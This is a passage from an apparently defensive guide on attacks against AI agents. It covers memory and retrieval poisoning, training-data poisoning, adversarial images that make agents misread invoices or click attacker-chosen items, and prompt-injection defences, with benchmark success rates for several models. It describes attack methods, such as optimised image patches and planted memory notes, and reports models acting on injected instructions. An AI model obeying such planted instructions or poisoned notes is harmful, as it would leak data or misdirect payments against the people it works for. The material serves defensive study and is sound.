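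Both attacks require someone who can get text into the store and predict what users will ask. For the purchasing agent, that could be a vendor. Staff may routinely add a vendor's brochure to the store, and the vendor can easily guess that someone will ask whether its parts are reliable.

### Agent memory

Attackers can corrupt an agent's memory without having direct access to it. In MINJA, a 2025 attack, the attacker only sends queries to the agent, as any user might. Its developers reported that the attack planted malicious records in memory more than 95% of the time and achieved the attacker's goal more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that these tests mostly used idealised conditions.

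*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker with even less access, who controlled only a document that the user asked the assistant to read. The attacker never saw the assistant's memory or took part in later conversations. The researchers tested six models and measured each stage separately. The ranges below run from the most resistant model to the least.

| Stage | False preferences and beliefs | False instructions about actions |
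|---|---|---|
| The assistant saves the note | 64.2–99.8% | 6.5–97.0% |
| A related request retrieves the note | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| The assistant acts on the retrieved note | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| The whole attack succeeds on a related request | 41.0–73.9% | 3.0–66.0% |
| The whole attack succeeds on an unrelated request | 0–1.0% | 0–5.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest model to get to save a note, but when a related request retrieved a false instruction about an action from its memory, it acted on the instruction 60% of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues also took 25 attacks that had already succeeded and tried them on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 of them planted the note on each site. Because the attacks were selected this way, the result shows that the problem exists in real products but not how often an average attack succeeds.

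Storing only what seems important does not reliably keep poison out of an agent's memory. *MemPoison* (2026) reports success rates of up to 95% against memory systems that do this. But an agent can retrieve a poisoned note without acting on it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested the same planted notes with different models. With the Letta memory system, GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the poison every time but carried out the attacker's aim in only 15% of later tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved it less often, in 72% of tasks, but carried out the aim in 46%. An operator should therefore test the model and memory system it uses, and measure what the agent does rather than what it retrieves.

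*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. The other memory attacks described here were also the work of researchers.

### Protecting training data

Most defences for training data are available only to the model's developer. Developers can't rely on write permissions because nobody controls who writes on the open web. They can, however, keep an allow list of trusted sources and give anonymous text less weight. An allow list fails when a trusted domain changes hands or a stranger comments on a trusted page. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text and filtering them more strictly.

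Hashes taken at collection protect against later changes. If the curator publishes a hash of each image, software can discard any image that no longer matches, which would stop the attack on expired domains. Six of the datasets in the 2023 study have since adopted such hashes. But websites also resize and re-encode images for legitimate reasons. When Carlini and colleagues checked one dataset five years after its first download, 2.9 million of its images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Hashes also don't help if the data was already poisoned when the curator collected it.

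For data that changes constantly, curators can delay publishing a snapshot and apply corrections made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that Wikipedia's editors catch from 50% to 90%. The delay works less well on pages that few people watch, and may not help at all against plausible false statements.

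De-duplication removes repeated documents, so it can stop an attacker who pastes the same text everywhere. But it made no difference in Graf and colleagues' simulations, and an attacker can use a language model to word every document differently. Outlier tests flag unusual examples, so they can miss poisoned examples made to look ordinary. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Most of the detection methods they tested found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half.

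Even a partial filter increases the number of documents an attacker has to plant. If 250 must get through, the attacker has to plant 2,500 when the filter removes 90% of them, and 25,000 when it removes 99%. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders because the attacker must plant the poison first, and the developer can then examine both the data and the finished model. Draganov and colleagues' results count against this view, at least for fine-tuning, because their filters failed even with a full description of the attack. Examining the model afterwards worked better. Direct questions revealed something odd in every test of a model with the simple pro-Reagan preference, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. The same questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

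Removing a poisoned document from the dataset does not remove what the model learned from it, so developers may have to retrain the model from scratch. The NSA and its partner agencies warn that a compromised model can pass the problem on to models built from it, and advise organisations to track the training data used throughout each model's lineage. An operator can ask the developer for that history, but the operator's main protection is to limit which actions the agent can take without approval.

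### Protecting retrieval stores and memory

Operators have more control over their own data stores. The manufacturer can let only named employees add documents, accept automatic updates only from sources on an allow list, and keep vendors' documents separate from its own purchasing policy. An approved employee may still add a poisoned brochure in good faith. Recording each document's author as well as its uploader would at least let the agent's software treat the brochure as a vendor's claim.

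Write permissions are harder to set for memory because the agent does the writing. Pulipaka and colleagues tried telling assistants not to save anything that outside documents asked them to remember. An optimised version of these instructions cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 saved false preferences and beliefs to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the defence raised it to 64.6%. With the same defence, the rate stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An operator can avoid relying on the model's judgement by having software block any new note written while the agent has an outside document open, unless an employee approves it. But the agent then fails to save useful facts, or employees get so many requests that they approve them without reading them.

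Filters can also look for signs of poisoning in retrieved passages. Texts planted by the PoisonedRAG attack must closely match the target question and promote the attacker's answer, while genuine passages usually cover a topic more broadly. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a filter that uses this difference to remove planted texts before the model writes its answer. Such a filter could wrongly remove a genuine passage that answers the question directly, or miss a false claim inside a longer, more general document.

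Corroboration means acting on a claim only if independent sources support it. The operator has to count authors rather than passages, because one attacker can plant five texts that make the same claim. Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar rule for training data, under which an attacker would have to poison many websites instead of one. Corroboration fails when several sites copy the same false report, and it can reject true information about a small new vendor that few people have written about. For important facts, one authoritative source, such as the public company register, is better than many web pages.

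Expiry dates limit how long a poisoned note can do harm. The manufacturer could delete notes about a vendor's reliability after 90 days. It could also bar the agent from keeping bank details in memory at all, since the payment system already holds the confirmed ones. Expiry doesn't prevent harm during the first 90 days. It also fails if the agent copies an old note into a new one, because the false claim then gets a new date. The copy should keep the original's date and sources.

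Rollback restores an earlier version of the store or memory after someone discovers the poison. The NSA and its partners recommend saving each lasting change to training data as a new, documented entry, and the same practice would give an operator earlier versions to restore. Staff also need to know what the poison has influenced. Suppose they learn that Norvik's email, record R-0411, was a forgery. If note R-0415, "Norvik is a safe vendor", lists that email among its sources, a search will find the note and any later notes that drew on it. If the agent saved the note without its sources, staff may have to delete everything the agent wrote after the email arrived, and any payment it has already made will still have to be recovered from the bank.

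## Adversarial examples: inputs built to be misread

An attacker who can't plant a note in an agent's memory or get it to follow an instruction may still be able to make it misread a document. An input built to do this is called an adversarial example. It could be a scanned invoice with changes that a person would barely notice. If the purchasing agent misreads the total, it can overpay even while following its instructions. ETSI uses the broader term "adversarial attack" for any attempt to cause errors or unintended outcomes with specially crafted inputs, and counts data poisoning as one type.

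### The definition and a worked example

Let *x* be an image, stored as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let *y* be the correct answer. The loss *L*(*x*, *y*) measures how wrong the model is and is high when the model gives *y* a low probability. The attacker looks for a change *d* that makes *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*) as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than a small limit *e*. To get a specific wrong answer, the attacker instead makes the loss for that answer as small as possible.

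The idea dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes could make image classifiers fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then published a quick way to compute such changes, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether a slightly brighter value would make the model more or less wrong. The method moves every pixel by the full *e* in the harmful direction:

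*d* = *e* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

A linear model shows why this works. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its 10,000 pixels by a weight and adding up the results. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.1. The attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score on average, so all 10,000 together add 10. Yet each pixel has moved by only about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image.

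Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.1, random changes typically shift the score by about 0.1, a hundredth as much as deliberate ones. A model can therefore cope well with grainy scans and still fail on one that somebody has deliberately altered.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same method to work. One of their networks misread 89.4% of altered handwritten digits that people could still read easily. That early work used small classifiers, but newer attacks also work on models that write text, because the attacker can adjust an image until the model is likely to write the attacker's chosen words. These newer attacks usually take many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time and trimming any change that exceeds *e*.

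### Misreading and obeying

An adversarial example makes the model see something that isn't there, whereas in prompt injection the model reads the attacker's words correctly and follows them. *MissClick* (2026) studies a clear case, in which altered screenshots make a model click outside the button it was looking for, or on a different one that the attacker chose.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images containing text that nobody can see at full size. Many AI systems shrink large images before the model reads them, and the text appears in the smaller version. The security company used this method to steal data through products including Google's Gemini CLI. This is prompt injection rather than an adversarial example, because the model reads the text correctly and follows it. A filter could find the text if it checked the smaller image.

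In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on computer-use agents, which work from screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard. They put an image patch on a web page and optimised its pixels until the agent's model wrote a command to run on the computer. The patch works like an adversarial example but has the effect of an injection, and a filter that looks for written instructions would find none.

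In tests on five models, the model produced the attacker's text in 84.5% of 600 cases, the agent's software accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and the attack achieved its goal, such as copying a private key, in 20.3%. One model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, produced the text every time, but the attack never achieved its goal. The researchers had trained each patch on the model it targeted. In a separate test, a patch worked in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position on the page and in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions.

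### Attacks on scans and screenshots

These attacks matter most when an agent acts on what it sees and no one checks its reading against the original. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) altered 1,000 invoice images to make two document-reading models give false answers. The attack was white-box, meaning the attacker knew the model's parameters and could compute its gradients. The attacker also knew which question the model would answer.

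Changes across the whole page produced the attacker's chosen answer almost 100% of the time on one model, Pix2Struct, and just under 80% of the time on the other, Donut. The models' answers to other questions mostly stayed the same, so a spot check of the date or the vendor's name might find nothing wrong. Forcing several false answers at once was harder, and the success rate on Donut fell almost to zero when the attack targeted only two answers.

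The false answers were phrases such as "Unclear". Pintore and colleagues say that the method would extend to false amounts or to hidden commands for another model, but they did not test either. Both models are also small and misread many unaltered invoices. The researchers also warn that hashes and signatures don't help if a dishonest vendor alters the image before signing it, and this applies to any model.

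In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) attacked more capable models by changing only the pixels inside a repeated "confidential" watermark. Qwen2.5-VL then failed on 96.81% of the questions it had answered correctly on clean pages, and InternVL2.5 failed on 71.93%. With an ordinary watermark, the failure rates were 4.01% and 8.90%. Volunteers judged all of the original text readable in about 98% of their ratings of the attacked pages, compared with 99.2% for clean pages. This attack was also white-box, but the attacker did not need to know the questions. It made the models answer incorrectly but did not control which wrong answers they gave.

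Web agents face a similar risk from product photos. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, tested agents on 2,250 tasks such as shopping and booking accommodation. The attacker controlled one image on the page and had white-box access to the agent's code and its open model. In each task, the agent had chosen a different item before the attack. With the altered image, it clicked the attacker's item 91.9% of the time on average. That average covers page layouts used to prepare the attack, and success fell by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points on new layouts. One of the agents usually completed the purchase or booking as well. The researchers swapped the images inside their own browser, so no real shop displayed them.

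An attacker who does not have the agent's model can prepare an image on another model and hope it also works on the agent's. In Han and colleagues' tests on web agents, 81.2% to 93.5% of attacks succeeded on models closely related to the one used to prepare the image, but only 4.5% to 23.8% succeeded on models from other families. An operator that uses an open model, or a commercial product built on one, should therefore assume that attackers can prepare images for it.

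Attacks are harder when the attacker can only submit images and read the output text. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on DeepSeek-OCR, a model that turns page images into text. Their pilot produced some badly garbled transcriptions, but none of the nine pages in the formal test met their strict criterion for success. They also failed to make the model write text of their choice. A criminal who wants an unfamiliar commercial model to output a specific false total probably faces a much harder task than the white-box results suggest.

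Closed models can still make visual mistakes. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) includes an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked in the wrong place after researchers added decoy icons to a screenshot. Systems that use separate text-recognition software are also vulnerable. In *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen Tien and Le (2025) found that the performance of such systems fell most when an attacker combined changes to the pixels, the recognised text and its recorded position on the page.

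### Transforming the image

An operator can compress or blur an image, or add noise to it, before the model reads it, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Han and colleagues tried this on the product photos in their web-agent tests. The accuracy column shows how often the agents still completed the tasks when there was no attack. It starts at 100% because the researchers used only tasks the agents could already do.

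| Treatment of the images | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| Blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Moderate noise | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Strong noise | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Only strong noise stopped more than half of the attacks, and it made the agents fail at many ordinary tasks. An attacker who expects a particular treatment can also include it when preparing the image. Three defences designed for other attacks on web agents left the attack's success rate between 86.5% and 91.9%. They looked for injected text, inconsistent image captions or risky actions, but this attack led to an ordinary click on a product.

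### Adversarial training

Developers can also generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to answer them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and altered images equal weight in training, which cut their network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network did misread an altered digit, it was still 81.4% confident on average, so an operator can't rely on low confidence to detect an attack.

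For models that handle both images and text, this training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) calls that loss inevitable, although its own method improved both accuracy and robustness over an earlier one. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. People scored about the same on the altered images, because roughly a tenth of them no longer matched their original labels.

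An operator that buys access to a model cannot retrain it this way, but it can ask the developer for test results. Those results show only that particular attacks failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked successful.

### A guarantee from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee of resistance to small changes in an image. Software adds different random noise to many copies of the image, has a classifier label each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the labels.

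Cohen and colleagues calculated how large a change the vote can withstand. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the classifier gives the winning label with probability at least *p*₁ and any other label with probability at most *p*₂. Then no change *d* whose length is less than *R* can alter the result, where

*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

The length of *d* is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*₁ = 90% and *p*₂ = 10%, the radius *R* is about 0.64. The change in the linear example has a length of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so this guarantee would not cover it. To cover every change shorter than 1, the winning label would need about 97.7% of the votes.

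On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier labelled 67% of images correctly. For 49% of images, it was both correct and guaranteed against any change shorter than 0.5. Software can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so each guarantee had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. At that rate, certifying 50,000 images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026). *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method nearly ten times faster.

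A smoothed classifier can also give an uncertified answer from only 100 copies of an image. This took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer for 12% of images, and an attacker could make it decline more often.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) finds that smoothing seems to suit large models better than other certification methods, but its guarantee is small compared with the attacks on documents. A greyscale page scanned at 150 dots per inch has about 2.2 million pixels. A guarantee with a radius of 1 would cover changes to about 65,000 of them, or 3%, by one brightness step each. The invoice attack on Pix2Struct could change every pixel by eight steps, which on such a page is a distance of about 46, measured the same way as the radius. Larger images tolerate more noise, which allows a larger radius but could also make small print unreadable.

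*Position* (2025), a critique of certified defences, explains that the guarantee also covers only changes added to pixel values. The guarantee is that the label will stay the same, even if it was wrong. It applies to a classifier that picks from a fixed list, so developers would have to adapt it for a model that writes out an invoice.

### Comparing an invoice with the order

The purchasing agent has a cheaper protection for payments, because the manufacturer already knows what it ordered. Suppose it ordered 400 bearings from Norvik at €12.50 each, and an altered scan makes the agent misread the total. Ordinary software, rather than the model, can compare each field with the manufacturer's own records:

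| Field | The agent's reading | The manufacturer's record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 400 | 400 | Match |
| Unit price | €12.50 | €12.50 | Match |
| Total for goods | €8,000 | €5,000 | Payment stops |
| Bank account | Ends in 4471 | Ends in 4471 | Match |
| Delivery charge | €180 | No entry | An employee checks the scan |

Comparing the invoice total with the order limits the loss even if the software doesn't detect the altered pixels. Without the comparison, a false total could be anything up to the agent's payment limit. If the software allows a 2% difference from the order, an attacker can gain at most €100 on the goods. The software can also check that the quantity multiplied by the unit price matches the total, so an attacker would have to falsify several fields consistently. The manufacturer could also pay the amount in the order and use the invoice only as a request for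 payment, so that a misread total could not change the amount paid.

The comparison works only if the order record is independent of the vendor's images. If the agent created the order by reading a scanned quotation from Norvik, the record may contain the same kind of error. A vendor could also send one invoice twice and alter the second scan so the agent reads a new invoice number. The software can catch this by tracking how much of each order remains unpaid. An attacker can still waste employees' time with scans that the agent can't read. The manufacturer could reduce this problem by asking vendors to send invoices as structured data. A dishonest vendor could enter a false total in that data, but an employee who opened the file would see the same number as the software.

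## Validating, sanitising and screening inputs

Validation, such as comparing an invoice with the order, is the most predictable check an operator can run on an input. Some manipulated text gets through validation, sanitisation and screening, so developers also mark data as data and train models not to obey instructions inside it.

### Validation

Validation works when someone can state in advance what a correct input looks like. For the purchasing agent, a type rule can require the due date to be a real date. A range rule can stop an invoice for 40,000 bearings if the factory normally buys 400. An allow list can limit attachments to a few file formats and accept invoices only from the email domains of approved vendors. Comparing the invoice with the order is a cross-check against a trusted record.

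Ordinary software applies the same checks every time, so an attacker can't get an exception by arguing or by trying again. If it rejects invoices with unknown bank accounts, it will reject such an invoice however many times the attacker submits it.

The rules let through anything that stays within them, such as a price inflated by less than the permitted margin. They also depend on accurate records. If a fraudster persuaded a clerk to change Norvik's bank details last month, the rules will accept a forged invoice that uses the new details and reject a genuine one. An allow list of domains is useful only if the mail system also authenticates senders, because anyone can type a false address in the "From" line. Honest vendors sometimes break the rules, and an employee has to handle each exception.

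Validation shows very little about whether free text is safe. A rule that allows up to 200 ordinary characters can let through both a request to leave a delivery at gate 4 and an instruction to leak prices.

### Sanitisation

Sanitisation removes content that the agent doesn't need, without deciding whether it is malicious. It can remove white text on a white background, comments in a page's code, document metadata and invisible characters. The fake documentation site that Zscaler found hid its instructions from human visitors, so software that passed on only visible text could have removed them. People can hide text in many ways, so software that works out what a reader would see is more reliable than software that checks for known tricks.

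Letters that look alike can have different character codes. Normalisation converts variants, such as the extra-wide letters in some East Asian text, to a standard form so that later checks recognise the words. Standard normalisation doesn't turn a Cyrillic letter into its Latin lookalike, so software should separately flag names and web addresses that mix alphabets.

The most thorough method is to reduce free text to fixed fields. For an invoice, software extracts the invoice number, date, currency, quantities, total and bank account, and passes only those to the agent. A currency field with three permitted values can't contain an instruction, although a free-text "notes" field can. If a language model extracts the fields, an injection may still make it enter a false total. The agent also loses any information that doesn't fit a field, such as a warning that half the order will arrive late.

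Removing hidden text does not protect against visible instructions, and it can delete useful content, such as image descriptions written for blind readers. Any change to a file also invalidates its signature, and stripping metadata may destroy part of its provenance record. The operator should therefore verify signatures and store the original before changing the file. The operator should also log what the software removed so that staff can follow up, for example by phoning a vendor whose invoice contained a hidden instruction.

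### Screening

Screening deals with text that fixed rules can't check. A classifier, usually a small model trained on labelled examples, scores the text, and software blocks anything above a threshold. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a commercial screen of this general kind. A second language model can instead answer a question about the text, such as whether it contains instructions addressed to an AI. This costs more and takes longer, but the second model can take the agent's task into account.

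Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes in many of its products. The probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag content that resembles an injected instruction. Other detectors look for "task drift", a change in the model's internal activity that suggests it has switched to a different task. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers have already evaded such detectors by adding a piece of text that works across many inputs.

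Screening can flag a message based on how it looks, but it can't establish who wrote the message, whether it is true or what the user has authorised. A second model used for screening also has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to manipulate that model too.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one item in 10,000 is malicious, and a screen catches 95% of malicious items but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million items, 100 are malicious and the screen catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms, or about 105 for every real attack it catches.

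If the purchasing agent reads 2,000 items a day, the screen will send employees about 20 false alarms a day and a real attack about every five days. Employees may soon start approving flagged items without reading them. The screen will also miss an attack about once every 100 days.

The ratio depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Share of items that are malicious | False alarms per attack caught |
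|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 105 |
| 1 in 78,000 | 821 |

The last row uses the injection rate per web address from the study that Check Point Research cited. A screen that is tolerable for a mailbox under constant attack could therefore be useless for ordinary web pages.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. An operator can also send flagged items to a second screen. If the second screen were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, the two would catch about 90 of the 100 attacks and produce about 100 false alarms, or 1.1 for each attack caught. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because real screens tend to make some of the same mistakes. Unusual but harmless text, for example, can trigger both.

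### One invoice email

Suppose Norvik emails an invoice for the 400 bearings, and somebody with access to Norvik's mailbox has added a note. It asks the manufacturer to include other vendors' latest prices in its reply, "as agreed". The manufacturer's software could process the email in this order:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Validate the source and format | Authenticate the sender's domain; check the attachment's type and size | Pass |
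| 2. Preserve the original | Verify any signature, compute a hash and store the file | Stored |
| 3. Sanitise | Remove hidden text and metadata; normalise characters | One line of white text removed and logged, a leftover from an invoice template |
| 4. Extract | Copy the invoice into fixed fields and one short note | Done |
| 5. Validate the fields | Compare quantity, price, total and bank account with the manufacturer's records | All match |
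| 6. Screen | Score the note for signs of injection | Below the threshold |
| 7. Mark | Label the fields and note as data from a vendor | The agent reads the note |

Normalisation comes before the comparisons so that two spellings of the same name match. The classifier screens text after sanitisation so that it receives the same text as the agent. The cheap, exact checks run before the classifier to save money and reduce the amount of text it has to process.

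The note still gets through because it is polite, visible and relevant to the order. If the agent only needs to pay the invoice, the manufacturer can drop the note at step 4 or send it to an employee. If the agent has to read the note, the outcome depends on whether the model treats it as a request to obey.

### Marking data

The simplest way to mark a document is to put delimiters, such as tags, at its start and end and tell the model in the system prompt not to follow instructions between them. Attackers can imitate the closing tag to make the rest of their text appear to come from outside the document. Software can make this harder by using a new, unpredictable tag each time.

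Spotlighting marks the text more heavily. For example, software can insert a special character between the words of a document, or encode the whole document, and tell the model to treat anything in that form only as information. Microsoft uses spotlighting to isolate untrusted inputs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Another method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the request is the last thing the model reads.

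*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that adaptive attackers, who revise their attacks in response to a defence, defeated most of twelve published defences. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching were among the defences tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks that NIST has also used to test agents. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. People also found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching, but these counts don't show which defence is stronger because they aren't success rates.

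Attackers can learn a lot from a defence's responses. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tests defences against an adaptive attacker who gets up to ten rounds with the defended agent. The attacker sees the agent's responses and, for some defences, an explanation of the decision. An operator can withhold some of this information by not telling outside senders why a filter blocked their message.

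### Training models to respect the boundary

Marks that separate instructions from data work better if the model has been trained to recognise them. StruQ, a method that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024, reserves special tokens for this purpose. Software deletes those tokens wherever they appear in the data, so an outsider can't forge the boundary. The researchers then train the model on examples in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct answer is a response to the original instruction alone.

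Each SecAlign training example pairs an input containing an injection with two answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. StruQ, by contrast, trains the model only on the correct answer.

An instruction hierarchy extends the idea from two levels to several. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed one that ranks the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then tool results. They trained models to follow lower-ranked instructions that are consistent with the higher-ranked ones and ignore the rest. This suits agents better than a ban on all instructions in data, which would also block legitimate ones. But the model still has to determine whether Norvik's note is consistent with what the employee asked for.

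All of these methods change the model, so an operator that rents one depends on its developer to apply them. Developers also need good attacks to train against. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had "saturated" commonly used robustness tests, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative.

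Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more collected attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times in different words. An operator comparing models should therefore ask how many attacks the developer used in training and how varied they were.

### Success rates of current models

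VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's system cards (reports on new models) give separate results for each kind of environment, while other companies' cards do not. The results below are for Claude Fable 5.1, from a card dated September 2026. Success rates are the share of attempts that succeeded, except in the first row, where they are the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the given number of tries. The security company Gray Swan supplied the first benchmark and the automated attacker used in the coding and computer-use tests.

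| Test | Attacker | Tries | Without injection probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmark, 37 scenarios | Fixed attacks that had worked on several other models | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% | Not tested |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Trained on these scenarios against earlier Claude models | 200 per scenario | 9.26%; 31 scenarios breached | 2.05%; 18 breached |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Trained for longer, on more varied attacks | 200 per scenario | 56.87%; 38 breached | 12.80%; 36 breached |
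| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Trained on these scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07%; 2 breached | 0.07%; 2 breached |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 per scenario | 2.64%; 10 breached | 0%; none breached |

In the browser test, the results in the last column also reflect a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The attackers in the general and browser tests did not adapt to Fable 5.1. The first coding attacker had adapted to the scenarios and to earlier models, but ran unchanged against Fable 5.1.

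Strengthening the attacker changed the coding results far more than choosing a newer model did. On the same 40 scenarios, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 with thinking rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up, and they risk detection each time they try. Still, an operator who saw only the 2.68% figure would have been badly misled about how Opus 5 copes with a determined attacker.

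The coding rates also reflect more than one model. When a separate safety classifier flags a request as possible hacking, Anthropic's software sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, the software rerouted about 64% of requests, and all the successful attacks came from these. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a breach, but they were not a random sample because the classifier had already removed the suspicious ones.

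On the general benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 tries 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from a company other than Anthropic, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without probes, but the other companies' public services may have included such protection. Anthropic left out models that were targeted in the competitions that produced the attacks, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals.

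Benchmarks also change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 tries. By September the figure was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to the results it reports. The article's headline refers to a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. None of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 with the full safeguards succeeded either. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, and an attacker who adapted to the safeguards might do better.

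In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. But it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so resistance to injection does not imply caution about harmful requests in general.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means about one indirect injection in 35 succeeded. Before comparing the indirect figure with Anthropic's results, an operator would need to know whether the attackers adapted and how many tries they had.

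The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with Gray Swan and several developers on a public competition that tested agents against human attackers, who adapt as they go. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, and every model failed at least once.

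Security companies report much worse results on simulated office work. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Simon Segal (2026) tested eight leading models on 147 scenarios from seven industries, and each model failed most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks, includes successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, and its makers know of no other benchmark that does. Security companies benefit from alarming results because they sell protection, and developers have a similar interest in reassuring results.

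Part of the gap may come from how testers count successes. In the first coding test on Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts but in 78% of scenarios, and a tester could accurately publish either figure. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a method from an October study of 14 models. The method uses an adaptive attacker and isolates individual variables, which makes it easier to tell why two results differ.

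### Repeated attempts

PYMNTS describes a 1% attack success rate that Anthropic reported as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. The reason is that attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once within 69 attempts.

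Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured rates for an older model, which show how far the formula can be out:

| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted from the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula overestimates the later rates, probably because some scenarios resist almost every attempt. But it could underestimate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure, since *p* would then rise over time.

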